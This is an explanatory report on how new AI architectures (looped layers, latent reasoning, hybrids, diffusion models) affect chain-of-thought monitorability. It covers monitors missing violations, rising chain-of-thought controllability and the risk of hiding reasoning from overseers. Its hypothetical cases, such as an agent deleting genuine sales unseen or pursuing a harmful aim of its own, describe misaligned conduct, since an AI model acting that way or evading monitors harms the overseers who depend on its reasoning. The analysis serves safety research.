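The most familiar way is to add layers. GPT-2 had 48 and GPT-3 had 96, according to a September 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten. Each extra layer has its own weights, which the developer must train and store.

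Recurrent depth gets more steps from the same weights by sending the data through some layers repeatedly. In 2025 Geiping and colleagues released a small model of this kind, Huginn, which repeats a group of its middle layers and runs the others once. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, give a formula for the effective depth of such a model:

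effective depth = fixed layers + (number of loops × looped layers)

Suppose a model has 10 layers at the bottom, then 20 layers that it runs four times, then 10 more at the top. Its effective depth is 10 + (4 × 20) + 10, or 100 sequential steps, although it has only 40 distinct layers. Some models loop every layer. The larger of ByteDance's two Ouro models normally runs all 48 of its layers four times, which gives 192 steps.

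The third design removes tokens from the reasoning. In Coconut, a method from 2024, the model feeds the list of numbers from its top layer straight back in at the bottom, where the next token would normally go. It can do this many times before it writes anything. If the 40-layer model did it 1,000 times, it would take about 40,000 steps without producing any text.

| Design | Distinct layers | Sequential steps before readable text |
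|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 40 | 40 |
| The same design with more layers | 100 | 100 |
| Recurrent depth (20 layers looped four times) | 40 | 100 |
| Internal states fed back 1,000 times | 40 | about 40,000 |

By this measure, the looped model is no more opaque than an ordinary transformer with 100 layers. The number of loops also limits how long it can compute before writing a token. By contrast, when a model feeds its internal states back in place of tokens, the hidden reasoning grows for as long as the model keeps thinking, so an overseer could see only the question and the answer.

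### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the performance of Astra, OpenAI's forthcoming model, but would also make less of its thinking visible. Hashim reports that an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development identified the technique as recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

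The reaction was strong partly because chain-of-thought monitoring had proved useful. In 2025, OpenAI said it had caught misbehaviour this way while training a model. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, many people argued that better monitoring of the agents' reasoning would have let the company step in much sooner.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". His point was that GPT-4, released in 2023, could do little in one pass, so a model at most twice as deep must still write down much of its reasoning. He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. When the publication Transformer asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to his post.

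Astral Codex Ten explains why the reply is somewhat persuasive. Suppose a harmful plan takes 1,000 steps of thought. A model that takes 100 steps between tokens has to put intermediate results into text about ten times, and one that takes 200 steps has to do so about five times. Either way, a monitor has several chances to notice the plan. Those chances are the same whether the extra steps come from loops or from additional layers, and few people objected when developers added layers. The danger would come from a model that could take all 1,000 steps before writing a token.

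Critics had two answers. First, some safety researchers think no company should take even a small step that weakens monitoring to improve performance, because each step makes the next one easier to justify. Korbak and colleagues had made a milder request in 2025, recommending that developers consider how their design decisions would affect monitorability. Second, outsiders couldn't check the claim. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so "within a factor of two" is a ratio to an unknown number. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, as Astral Codex Ten assumes for illustration, Astra could have up to 240 steps.

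The argument about depth also leaves out how much a model achieves in each step. Two models with the same number of steps could differ greatly in the difficulty of the problems they can solve without writing, just as people differ in how much arithmetic they can do in their heads. OpenAI's own results suggest that this matters. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says the system card for Astra reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Astra was significantly less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths.

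OpenAI denied that the architecture was to blame. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at the company and the first author of the 2025 paper, attributed the decline to the models' growing intelligence. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* says that greater capability explains a large part of the decline, but probably not all of it. It suggests that the training data may also be a cause, since it may now contain many examples of companies monitoring chains of thought.

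The same post points out that OpenAI's explanation is more worrying, because a developer can remove a loop from its next model but won't want to make that model less intelligent. The post argues that if capability alone caused the fall, chain-of-thought monitoring is unlikely to survive another year without work to improve it.

OpenAI later dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Webtekno's *İşten Çıkarılan 3 OpenAI Araştırmacısından Kritik Çağrı*, the company said they had broken its policies and shared sensitive information with an outside AI safety organisation. It also said the dismissals were unrelated to their raising safety concerns. The three have since called for work to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI says it also supports.

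### Measuring what a model can do without writing

Opaque serial depth limits how much hidden reasoning a model can do, but it is a poor measure of how well the model uses the steps it has. The model's time horizon without a chain of thought comes closer to measuring that.

The AI Security Institute estimates that, without written reasoning or tools, Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a person 30 minutes. In ordinary use, with both, it can do tasks that would take a person about a working week. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that writing and tools together increase the length of task Astra can do by a factor of about 80. A monitor that reads the text should therefore still see part of any plan that would take a person days to work out, but it may not see the reasoning behind an action that a person could work out in 20 minutes.

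Other tests had similar results. Wang and colleagues cite findings that Astra does well on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in sequence, and that it can solve complex reasoning problems without a chain of thought. To answer "Who was prime minister when the author of this novel was born?", for example, a model must identify the author, then the author's birth year, then the prime minister. Earlier models often had to write down these intermediate results.

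Monitorability evaluations test the monitor and the text together. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) describes the set of three types of test that OpenAI introduced in December 2025. Intervention tests change something in the input and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Process tests check whether the monitor can tell how the model reached its answer, and outcome-property tests check whether it can tell that the result has a particular property, such as being harmful.

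The score Wang and colleagues use for intervention tests shows how the measurement works. Suppose a hint raises a model's success rate on a question from 20 to 80 per cent.

1. The hint accounts for 60 of those 80 percentage points, so at least 75 per cent of the correct answers depended on it.
2. A monitor reads the chains of thought behind the correct answers and flags those that show the model relying on the hint. Suppose it flags 45 per cent.
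3. The score is 45 divided by 75, or 0.6. A score of 1, which is the maximum, would mean that the monitor had flagged at least as many cases as the hint must have caused.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presented reading a model's chain of thought as potentially far more effective than looking only at its actions and outputs. A more recent simulation, described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), complicates this. The AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra check records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it could also read the full chain of thought.

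One possible reason is that a plausible explanation makes a bad action look acceptable. The monitor and the monitored model also came from the same family, so they may have had similar blind spots. The result shows that readable reasoning can mislead the model that checks it. But OpenAI hasn't published the number of records in the comparison or an explanation for the result, so we can't conclude that reading the reasoning usually makes monitoring worse. In other experiments, the reasoning revealed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only the actions.

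A model's written reasoning was never a complete record of how it reached its answer. In April 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. These figures may understate how faithful the written reasoning is. Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never mentions it. Under other measures, over half of some models' supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful.

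Another measure, controllability, is the share of attempts in which a model succeeds in changing its chain of thought when told to, for instance by avoiding a certain word. A low score is good for safety because it suggests that the text is an unedited by-product of the model's reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives scores from March 2026 of 0.1 to 36.1 per cent across more than 13 models, with most below 10 per cent. OpenAI's own article on the results was titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

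Six months later Astra scored 60.9 per cent on chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, scored 16.1 per cent and 1.7 per cent on chains of the same length. Scores fall as chains get longer, so results from tests of different lengths are hard to compare, but these three scores are for the same range and show a very steep rise.

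Astra's behaviour didn't worsen in the same way. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it triggered about half as many serious warning flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra hid reasoning inside text that appeared to be about something else, and it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Both findings are reassuring, but the first relies on OpenAI's own monitoring, and a low number of flags becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour as models become harder to monitor.

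### OpenAI's four factors

In November 2026 OpenAI published a more systematic explanation of the decline, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* The study relates four factors (pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data) to two indirect signs of monitorability: how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. According to Inc. Russia, the study covers changes in training from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

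| Factor | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models that predict text better can reason better without writing |
| Architecture | Some changes also improve reasoning without writing |
| Reinforcement learning | It can increase a model's control over its chain of thought |
| Model-generated data | It can also increase that control |

#### Pretraining

The pretraining result is probably the hardest to address. OpenAI measures how well a model predicts unseen text by log-perplexity, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the correct token. Lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, measured mainly on the company's own code. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token has risen from about 37 to 47 per cent.

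Better prediction leads to more hidden reasoning because human writing often leaves out intermediate steps. A textbook may give the answer to a sum straight after the question, and a programmer may write the right line of code without a comment. To predict the next token here, a network has to do the missing steps inside its layers. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with better prediction scores are consistently better at working without written reasoning. Every frontier developer tries to improve prediction scores, whatever its view of latent reasoning.

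#### Architecture

The result on architecture confirms that some design changes make models better at reasoning without text. This weakens the claim that recurrent depth didn't contribute to Astra's decline, but it doesn't show how much of the decline these changes caused.

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of looping more directly. They ran two small Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, at four, six and eight loops. Going from four loops to eight raises the larger model's effective depth from 192 to 384 layers. The weights stay the same, so any change in the results must come from the looping. The models answered questions from eight sets of tasks after receiving a hint or an extra condition, sometimes with an instruction not to mention it.

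On three of the eight sets, monitorability fell as the number of loops rose, but only when the models were told to conceal the hint. In the smaller model, going from four loops to eight lowered the score from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic questions, from 40.8 to 23.6 on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 on engineering. On the other five sets, monitorability changed little. The models solved about as many problems as before, so worse performance doesn't explain the drop.

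Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no sign that the looped models were consistently harder to monitor. This comparison is less reliable because the models also differ in their training data and post-training. Together, the results suggest that extra loops can make a model harder to monitor in some conditions, but that looping alone doesn't make its reasoning unreadable. The results are only a rough guide to Astra, which is far more capable than a model with a few billion weights.

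#### Reinforcement learning and model-generated data

OpenAI found in November that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, which appears to contradict its earlier work. The Decoder reported in March that reinforcement learning with checkable answers had reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten during training. Both findings could be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training that checks only the final answer doesn't reward a model for following instructions about how it reasons, but newer training may reward following instructions more broadly.

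Training can also put pressure on a model's written reasoning by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that it mistakenly graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Such grading gives a model an incentive to write reasoning that the grader likes. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability in these cases, but it expects that enough of this pressure would cause one, and it still aims to avoid grading chains of thought.

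OpenAI calls its two signs imperfect. Controllability is fairly clearly so, because a model that can rewrite its reasoning on request may have no tendency to do so unasked, and in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitoring. OpenAI still concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This admission is significant because OpenAI's safety arguments have relied on such monitoring, and it doesn't depend on any move to latent reasoning.

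### Would developers give up written reasoning altogether?

The main reason to use latent reasoning is that it could make models more capable. A model that could pass its full internal state from one step to the next would lose less information, and could perhaps keep several lines of thought open at once. It might also be faster, but only if one hidden step replaces several tokens, because each hidden step still passes through all the model's layers and so takes about as much computation as writing a token. Users would then get answers sooner and pay less for them, and a cheaper model that reasons better would help people who rely on AI for medical or scientific questions.

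Recurrent depth has more limited benefits. In the example above, the looped model does 2.5 times as much computation per token, equivalent to 100 layers instead of 40, so it must use over 60 per cent fewer tokens to save any computation on a task. Its main advantage is that it has far fewer weights to store than a model with 100 distinct layers. But repeating a layer adds no new knowledge. Astral Codex Ten compares it to giving a mathematician more time with a problem, which often helps, though a better mathematician would help more. When total computation is fixed, more loops also mean fewer written tokens, so at some point extra looping stops being worthwhile.

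Cost also discourages readable reasoning in models that keep a written chain of thought. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI had previously found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, so a company that answers millions of requests a day has an obvious reason to choose the larger one.

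The best argument against a full move from reasoning in text to reasoning in internal states is that nobody has a good way to do the training at scale. Pretraining works well partly because the developer already has the whole text, so the chips can process all 1,000 positions of a 1,000-token passage at the same time. If each position needed the final internal state from the one before, the chips would have to process them one after another, and most of their capacity would sit idle.

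Human text also contains no examples of hidden thoughts. Astral Codex Ten points out that models learn to use a chain of thought partly by reading how people reason through problems in writing, but nobody can collect similar examples of useful internal states. Reinforcement learning might discover these states, but the training signal would have to pass back through tens of thousands of steps, and it tends to fade or become unstable over that many. Small errors could also build up, because feeding a model's internal numbers back into it keeps slight inaccuracies that choosing a token would discard.

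These problems make a full move difficult, but probably not impossible. Coconut starts with a model that reasons in text and replaces its written steps with hidden ones in stages, so a developer can leave the expensive pretraining unchanged. Developers also tend to adapt chips and training methods to whatever works. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which such a method is adopted around April 2027. That now looks early for a full version, since the public evidence points only to limited looping. But a decade allows much more time, and if one developer made latent reasoning work well, all the others would be under pressure to follow.

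Developers have their own reasons to keep the text. Engineers read it to find out why a model failed, and a model with thousands of hidden steps would be much harder to repair. Agents also have to write text or code whenever they use a tool, and usually when they communicate with one another, although they might come to exchange some messages that people can't read. None of this guarantees that the text will contain the reasoning that matters. Over the next few years, models will most likely keep writing text but do a growing share of their reasoning in hidden steps. A complete switch to hidden reasoning by 2036 is possible, but it depends on a training breakthrough that nobody has yet shown at scale.

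Either course would raise the risk of loss of control more than the risk of misuse. A person who wants help with a crime has to ask for it, and classifiers can still check the request and the answer. If a model has a harmful aim of its own, there may be no request to check, and its chain of thought may be the only early sign. The risk of accidents would also rise. In the shop example, the agent might delete genuine sales without writing anything that revealed its mistake.

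### Ways to keep or replace the window

If the text stops revealing enough, overseers could try to read the model's internal numbers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, train simple programs called probes to detect patterns in a model's internal state, such as those that accompany deception. OpenAI is investigating this kind of monitoring as an alternative to relying on the text alone. Its advantage is that it examines the computation directly instead of the model's account of it. But a probe detects only what it was trained to find, so it can miss an unexpected plan that a person reading a chain of thought could notice. Astral Codex Ten describes the science of reading internal states as in its infancy, and tools built for ordinary models might need new tests before anyone could trust them on looped ones.

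Developers could also train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought has high mutual information with its output, meaning that knowing the reasoning makes the output much easier to predict. The reward doesn't depend on a monitor's judgment, so the model has no direct incentive to write reasoning that a monitor would rate highly.

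The method improved monitorability in three models whose chains of thought the researchers had deliberately made less useful, and also in models they hadn't altered. This is the most encouraging result so far, because it suggests developers can reverse at least some of the loss. Nobody has yet reported using the method on a frontier model. Even if it works there, a chain of thought can predict the answer well and still leave out why the model gave it.

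Disclosure would help outsiders judge whether the problem is getting worse. On 10 September 2026, nine days after the report about Astra, the safety organisation Redwood Research published its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*, which *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites. Such tracking would address the main weakness in Pachocki's reply, that nobody outside the company could check it. A developer could publish a model's scores on monitorability tests, its time horizon without a chain of thought, and its opaque serial depth, which would not reveal how the layers were arranged. To isolate the effect of architecture, the developer would also need to compare models that differ in little else, as Wang and colleagues did with loops.

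OpenAI has already released much of its evaluation suite so that other developers can report comparable results, and has added scores to the system cards of older models going back to o3. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' skill at prediction relates to their time horizons without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. Developers would have to agree on the tests, because a company that designs its own can choose ones that make its model look good.

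Disclosure can reveal a decline without stopping it. In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone for crossing the limits would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects models with a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 to bring further transformative capabilities. He also expects the main methods of checking alignment to deteriorate further.

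A limit based on prediction would cover the factor that seems to drive hidden reasoning most steadily, but it would miss others. A developer could add loops or change its reinforcement learning without affecting log-perplexity much. Companies also measure log-perplexity on different data, so they would first need a way to compare results. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI has promised not to accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" but hasn't defined that limit. Two months after Astra, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra even though results on some of its monitoring tests had declined further. OpenAI evidently didn't think the model had reached the limit, and outsiders can't tell how close it came.

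## Will another architecture replace the transformer?

Another architecture seems unlikely to replace the transformer outright by 2036, but developers may replace most of its parts and keep the name. Several developers have already released models in which most layers use something that needs less compute than attention, and this mixture did better than a pure transformer in the best controlled tests.

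### What attention costs

Attention lets each token draw on every earlier one, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Doubling a passage from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises the number of token pairs from about 500,000 to about 2 million. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, an essay on a personal blog, cites a proof by Keles and colleagues as evidence that this growth is a mathematical limit, which better engineering can't remove.

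Attention also needs a lot of memory. To avoid repeating calculations, the software stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for each token in every layer. The model compares later tokens with the key, and the value holds the information they receive if they match. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (units that store keys and values in parallel). Each key or value contains 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes.

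80 × 8 × 128 × 2 (one key and one value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes

The model's keys and values take up about 0.33 MB per token, or about 330 GB for a million tokens. If the model had 70 billion weights stored at the same precision, they would take up only 140 GB, and every user could share them, whereas each conversation needs its own keys and values.

Developers already use versions of attention that need less memory. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the storage one layer needs for about 32,000 tokens. An attention layer needs 512 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte) with 32 separate key-value heads and 128 MiB with 8 shared ones. If each token can attend to only the last 4,096 tokens, the layer needs 16 MiB. Gated DeltaNet, the alternative layer chosen in the paper, needs 1.05 MiB, however long the text is.

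### A summary of fixed size

Gated DeltaNet belongs to a family of designs that replace the transformer's growing store of information about earlier tokens with a summary of fixed size. The best-known members are state-space models such as Mamba. Each layer keeps its summary in a grid of numbers, called the state, and updates it with every token.

1. It fades the old state by a factor *a*, between 0 and 1. In Mamba this factor depends on the current token, so the layer can retain an important fact and discard filler. Earlier state-space models applied the same rule to every token.
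2. It adds the token's value *v* to the state under the token's key *k*.
3. It reads from the state with a query *q* and passes the result upwards.

In simplified form, the new state is *S′* = *aS* + *vk*ᵀ, and the output is *S′q*. The grid never grows, so processing the millionth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth. Because the update is linear, chips can also process many positions at once during training, which they can't do with the internal states that Coconut feeds back into the model.

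The disadvantage of a fixed-size state is that it loses detail. If an agent reads 50,000 invoices, attention lets it retrieve the exact number on any of them, but a fixed-size state has to blend many of them together. Gated DeltaNet reduces the blending by partly erasing what the state already holds under a key before writing a new value there.

Transformers have a different weakness. According to Merrill and colleagues, they can't reliably track state, which means following something through a long series of changes, such as a ball under shuffled cups or a variable in a running program. The version of Gated DeltaNet that Merrill and colleagues used can do this reliably.

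### Hybrids

A hybrid keeps some attention layers for exact recall and uses fixed-size memory in the other layers. For the 80-layer model above, the saving is roughly proportional to the number of attention layers replaced.

| Layers that keep attention | Memory for a million tokens |
|---|---|
| All 80 | 330 GB |
| One in four | 82 GB |
| One in eight | 41 GB |
| None | probably under 1 GB |

Several large released models use this hybrid design. *What Comes After LLMs?* (2026), a technical blog post, lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which uses Mamba-2. Merrill and colleagues also name Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H, which has attention in 8 per cent of its layers. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a model with hundreds of billions of weights and one attention layer for every seven layers that need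 less computation. Leading closed models may also be hybrids.

In the best like-for-like test, Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI trained a hybrid to match an existing transformer, Olmo 3 7B, as closely as they could. Both models have about 7 billion weights and were pretrained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Three-quarters of Olmo 3's layers use attention with a limited look-back, and the hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid needed 49 per cent fewer training tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table gives scores from later in training.

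| Test | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo Hybrid 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Programming | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Science and technology, multiple choice | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| MMLU Pro, a harder exam | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| LBPP, a separate programming test | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| RULER, a long-text test, at 64,000 tokens | 70.9 | 76.9 |

The transformer scored higher than the hybrid on RULER at 4,000 tokens, 95.8 to 92.8, so the hybrid's advantage on that benchmark is specific to long texts. The two models also differ slightly in size and in some details of training.

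Merrill and colleagues ran smaller experiments with identical data, and measured error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. At about a billion weights, the transformer scored 0.682, a pure Gated DeltaNet model 0.677 and the hybrid 0.669. Pure Mamba-2 was clearly worse, at 0.718. The hybrid's error was 6.8 per cent below the transformer's in the smallest models, with 60 million weights, but only 1.9 per cent below it at a billion. The sizes don't match exactly and the trend is uneven, but a frontier model may gain less than a small one. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* cites another controlled comparison, at 8 billion weights, in which a hybrid with a small share of attention also beat both pure designs.

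### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models change the order in which a model writes. In the most common version, the process works like this:

1. The software fills the space for the answer with blanks.
2. The network predicts a token for every blank at once.
3. The software keeps the most confident predictions and leaves the other positions blank.
4. The network runs again, with the kept tokens as extra context, until no blanks remain.

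Nvidia released Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion in May 2026. According to *What Comes After LLMs?*, it produces nearly six times as many tokens per pass as Qwen3-8B, an ordinary transformer, with competitive accuracy. At that rate, a 1,200-token answer would take about 200 passes instead of 1,200. It wouldn't necessarily arrive six times sooner, because working on many positions in a pass takes more computation than working on one. Ordinary models can also produce several tokens per pass through speculative decoding, in which the main model checks a quickly generated draft, with no change in output quality.

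According to the same post, ordinary models are still better for precise technical text. Nvidia's model can generate text with either method, which suggests that the two may coexist. Most diffusion language models also use a transformer, so attention would remain in use even if they replaced ordinary models.

### A cheap model that reasons without words

On 29 August 2026, Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reported that a model from the company Pathway cost up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. The researchers presented it as the start of a "post-transformer" era, but the primary paper, *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026), supports a much narrower claim.

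BDH-CQ has 150 million weights and solves some of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. BDH-CQ reads the examples into a fixed-size memory, updates a hidden workspace repeatedly and outputs only the answer. With two attempts per puzzle, it solved 118 of the 400 public puzzles, or 29.5 per cent.

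Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, so it cost about $0.0007. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, at its low setting, scored 34.2 per cent and cost $0.04 per puzzle, about 57 times as much. After OpenAI cut the model's price by 80 per cent, it cost about 11 times as much.

The comparison is between Pathway's estimated hardware cost and OpenAI's retail price. It also compares a model trained on puzzles of this kind with a general-purpose model that scored higher. Elsewhere in the paper, Engdahl and colleagues give a cost of $0.00265 per puzzle for the same 118 correct answers, which would reduce the 11-fold advantage to about threefold. The independent auditors reproduced the score without access to the weights, but they are also co-authors.

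Above all, the paper doesn't compare the model with a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, so nobody can tell how much of the result comes from the architecture. Engdahl and colleagues keep the exact update rules secret. They mention early experiments with up to 600 billion weights but give no scores for them. The model did well at sorting up to five bars by height, but with eight bars it got only 1 of 24 answers right.

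More hidden computation raised the model's score from 21 to 29.5 per cent. This matters for safety because it shows that the model does better when it reasons for longer without writing anything down. Pathway considers this an advantage. Its chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, said in an interview, Lorica's *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026), that putting reasoning into words is not the best way to reason.

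### The Frankle–Rush wager

In 2022 the researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet on whether the transformer would keep its lead. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like" model still holds the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins if not. Ecosyste.ms' *transformers-bet* dates the code for the bet's website to 2 March 2022.

By October 2022, Rush already expected to lose the bet. He explained in Potts's *Podcast episode* (2022) that companies have to plan very large models years ahead and won't risk major changes. He also described a loop in which chip makers design hardware for transformers, which makes alternatives harder to try.

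Forecasters mostly agree with him. On Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), the estimated probability that transformers would still lead rose from 90 per cent in February 2025 to 98 per cent that November, though only 19 people had taken part. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market, was at only 64 per cent in April 2026. Traders had asked whether hybrids count, which the published terms leave unclear. Rush himself wasn't sure whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks would count.

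Frankle will almost certainly win the bet if hybrids count as transformer-like, because no model without attention is known to lead the main language benchmarks. If they don't count, the result could depend on designs that companies keep secret. Another market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, counts linear attention as attention. Linear attention is closely related to Gated DeltaNet. Under that market's definition, even a model with no ordinary attention could be a transformer.

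### Absorption or replacement

The evidence suggests that developers will gradually replace parts of the transformer while keeping its overall structure. Hybrid models do this, and developers don't have to train them from scratch. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes how to convert a trained transformer into a hybrid. Developers choose which layers keep full attention, give the others linear attention, and train the model further to recover lost performance. Choosing the layers is the difficult part, because a 48-layer model has about 70 billion ways to keep full attention in 12 of them.

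Absorbing these designs into the transformer could still lead to its replacement. Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks, which also carry a state from token to token, and the transformer's inventors dropped the recurrence in 2017. Hybrids could similarly drop attention if researchers found a fixed-size memory that recalled details reliably. Small models built only from Gated DeltaNet layers slightly outperformed transformers, which makes this more plausible than it was with Mamba-2.

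Some influential people expect a larger change. *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, betting that someone will find an architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. In June 2026 OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, from Google to lead its architecture research, according to Huxiu's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). Altman's bet and the hire show that a well-funded search is under way, but not that anyone has found a replacement. Shazeer's team could just as well produce a better hybrid.

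### What would change for safety

#### Readable reasoning

Hybrids and pure state-space models still write one token after another, so their chains of thought would keep a readable order but might contain less. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that on some formal tasks a hybrid needs fewer written steps than a standard transformer. The hybrid's fixed-size memory carries intermediate results forward, so the model doesn't have to write them down. How much this matters for ordinary reasoning is unknown. Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be good models for testing this, since they differ in little besides architecture and anyone can download them.

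A diffusion model can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, so it can settle on its answer first and then write steps that lead to it. A monitor that reads the reasoning as it is written and intervenes before a harmful action would have less warning, and the finished text wouldn't show which part came first. Developers could reduce the problem by saving every intermediate draft, or by having the model finish one block of text before it starts the next. A system like BDH-CQ has no written reasoning to monitor.

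#### Interpretability tools

Some tools for studying a network's internals should carry over to hybrids. Probes, for example, read the numbers that pass between layers, which hybrids still have, although researchers would have to retrain the probes for each model. Tools that trace attention would be less useful. They show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one in an attention layer, but a hybrid's other layers mix those contributions together in a fixed-size state.

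Looking only at a hybrid's remaining attention layers would also be misleading. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the layers that need less compute build the query that attention then uses to retrieve information. A researcher can therefore see what the model looked up by studying the attention layer, but the reason for the lookup lies in the other layers, which are harder to read.

Researchers have good material for adapting their tools. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies unusually large internal values in public models that range from all attention to none, with models of the same size trained on the same data. It describes spikes just before the attention layers and plateaus between them, so a tool built around an ordinary transformer's pattern could misread a hybrid. For diffusion models, researchers could keep many transformer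 tools but would have to follow each position through repeated revisions, which often depend on later text as well as earlier text.

#### Cheaper memory and local use

Long memory that needs less computation would help people who need an AI system to work through a large body of code or years of medical records. It would also lower the cost of long tasks for criminals and let capable open-weight models run on smaller machines. Some versions of Qwen 3.5 use only 3 billion weights for each token, which reduces the computation further. A person who runs such a model at home avoids the logging and blocking a central host can provide. Diffusion would mainly make answers faster. A specialist model as small as BDH-CQ could run on very modest hardware, though so far it solves only puzzles.

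Fixed-size memory also makes an agent's past harder to inspect. Today an agent's record of a long job is mostly text, which an overseer can search for a suspicious instruction or a false belief. If a developer saved a hybrid's internal state from one session to the next and discarded the text, the agent could act on information that nobody could read, even though its weights had never changed.

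## Will AI systems keep learning after release?

Many AI agents already carry lessons from one job to the next, mostly as written notes. At least one company also retrains a coding model on its customers' reactions, producing new weights as often as every five hours. There is no public evidence that a leading developer sells a general-purpose model whose weights change separately for each customer. If such models become common by 2036, tests before release will reveal much less about the systems people use.

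### Context, notes and weights

Suppose the shop's agent discovers that one supplier reuses its invoice numbers every January. The location of this lesson matters a lot for safety, though people might say the agent "remembers" it wherever it is stored.

| Where the lesson is | How long it lasts | How an overseer can check it | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context, meaning the text the model is processing | Until the job ends | Read the text | Start a new job |
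| Notes that the scaffolding stores outside the model | Until someone deletes them | Read the notes | Delete the entry |
| The weights | Until later training overwrites it | Test the model or study its internals | No reliable way to remove one lesson by itself |

An AI system that saves notes or updates its weights is learning continually, because it keeps what it learned after the job ends. A longer context only delays forgetting. If a worker reads and thinks 40,000 tokens a day, a context of a million tokens fills up in 25 days.

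Notes can cover years, but the model has to find the relevant ones and ignore the rest. The forum post *When Memories Get Good* describes how the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note, while Claude ignored it. Notes also suit facts better than skills. An agent can write down a supplier's habits, but it would struggle to record an experienced bookkeeper's sense of which transactions look wrong.

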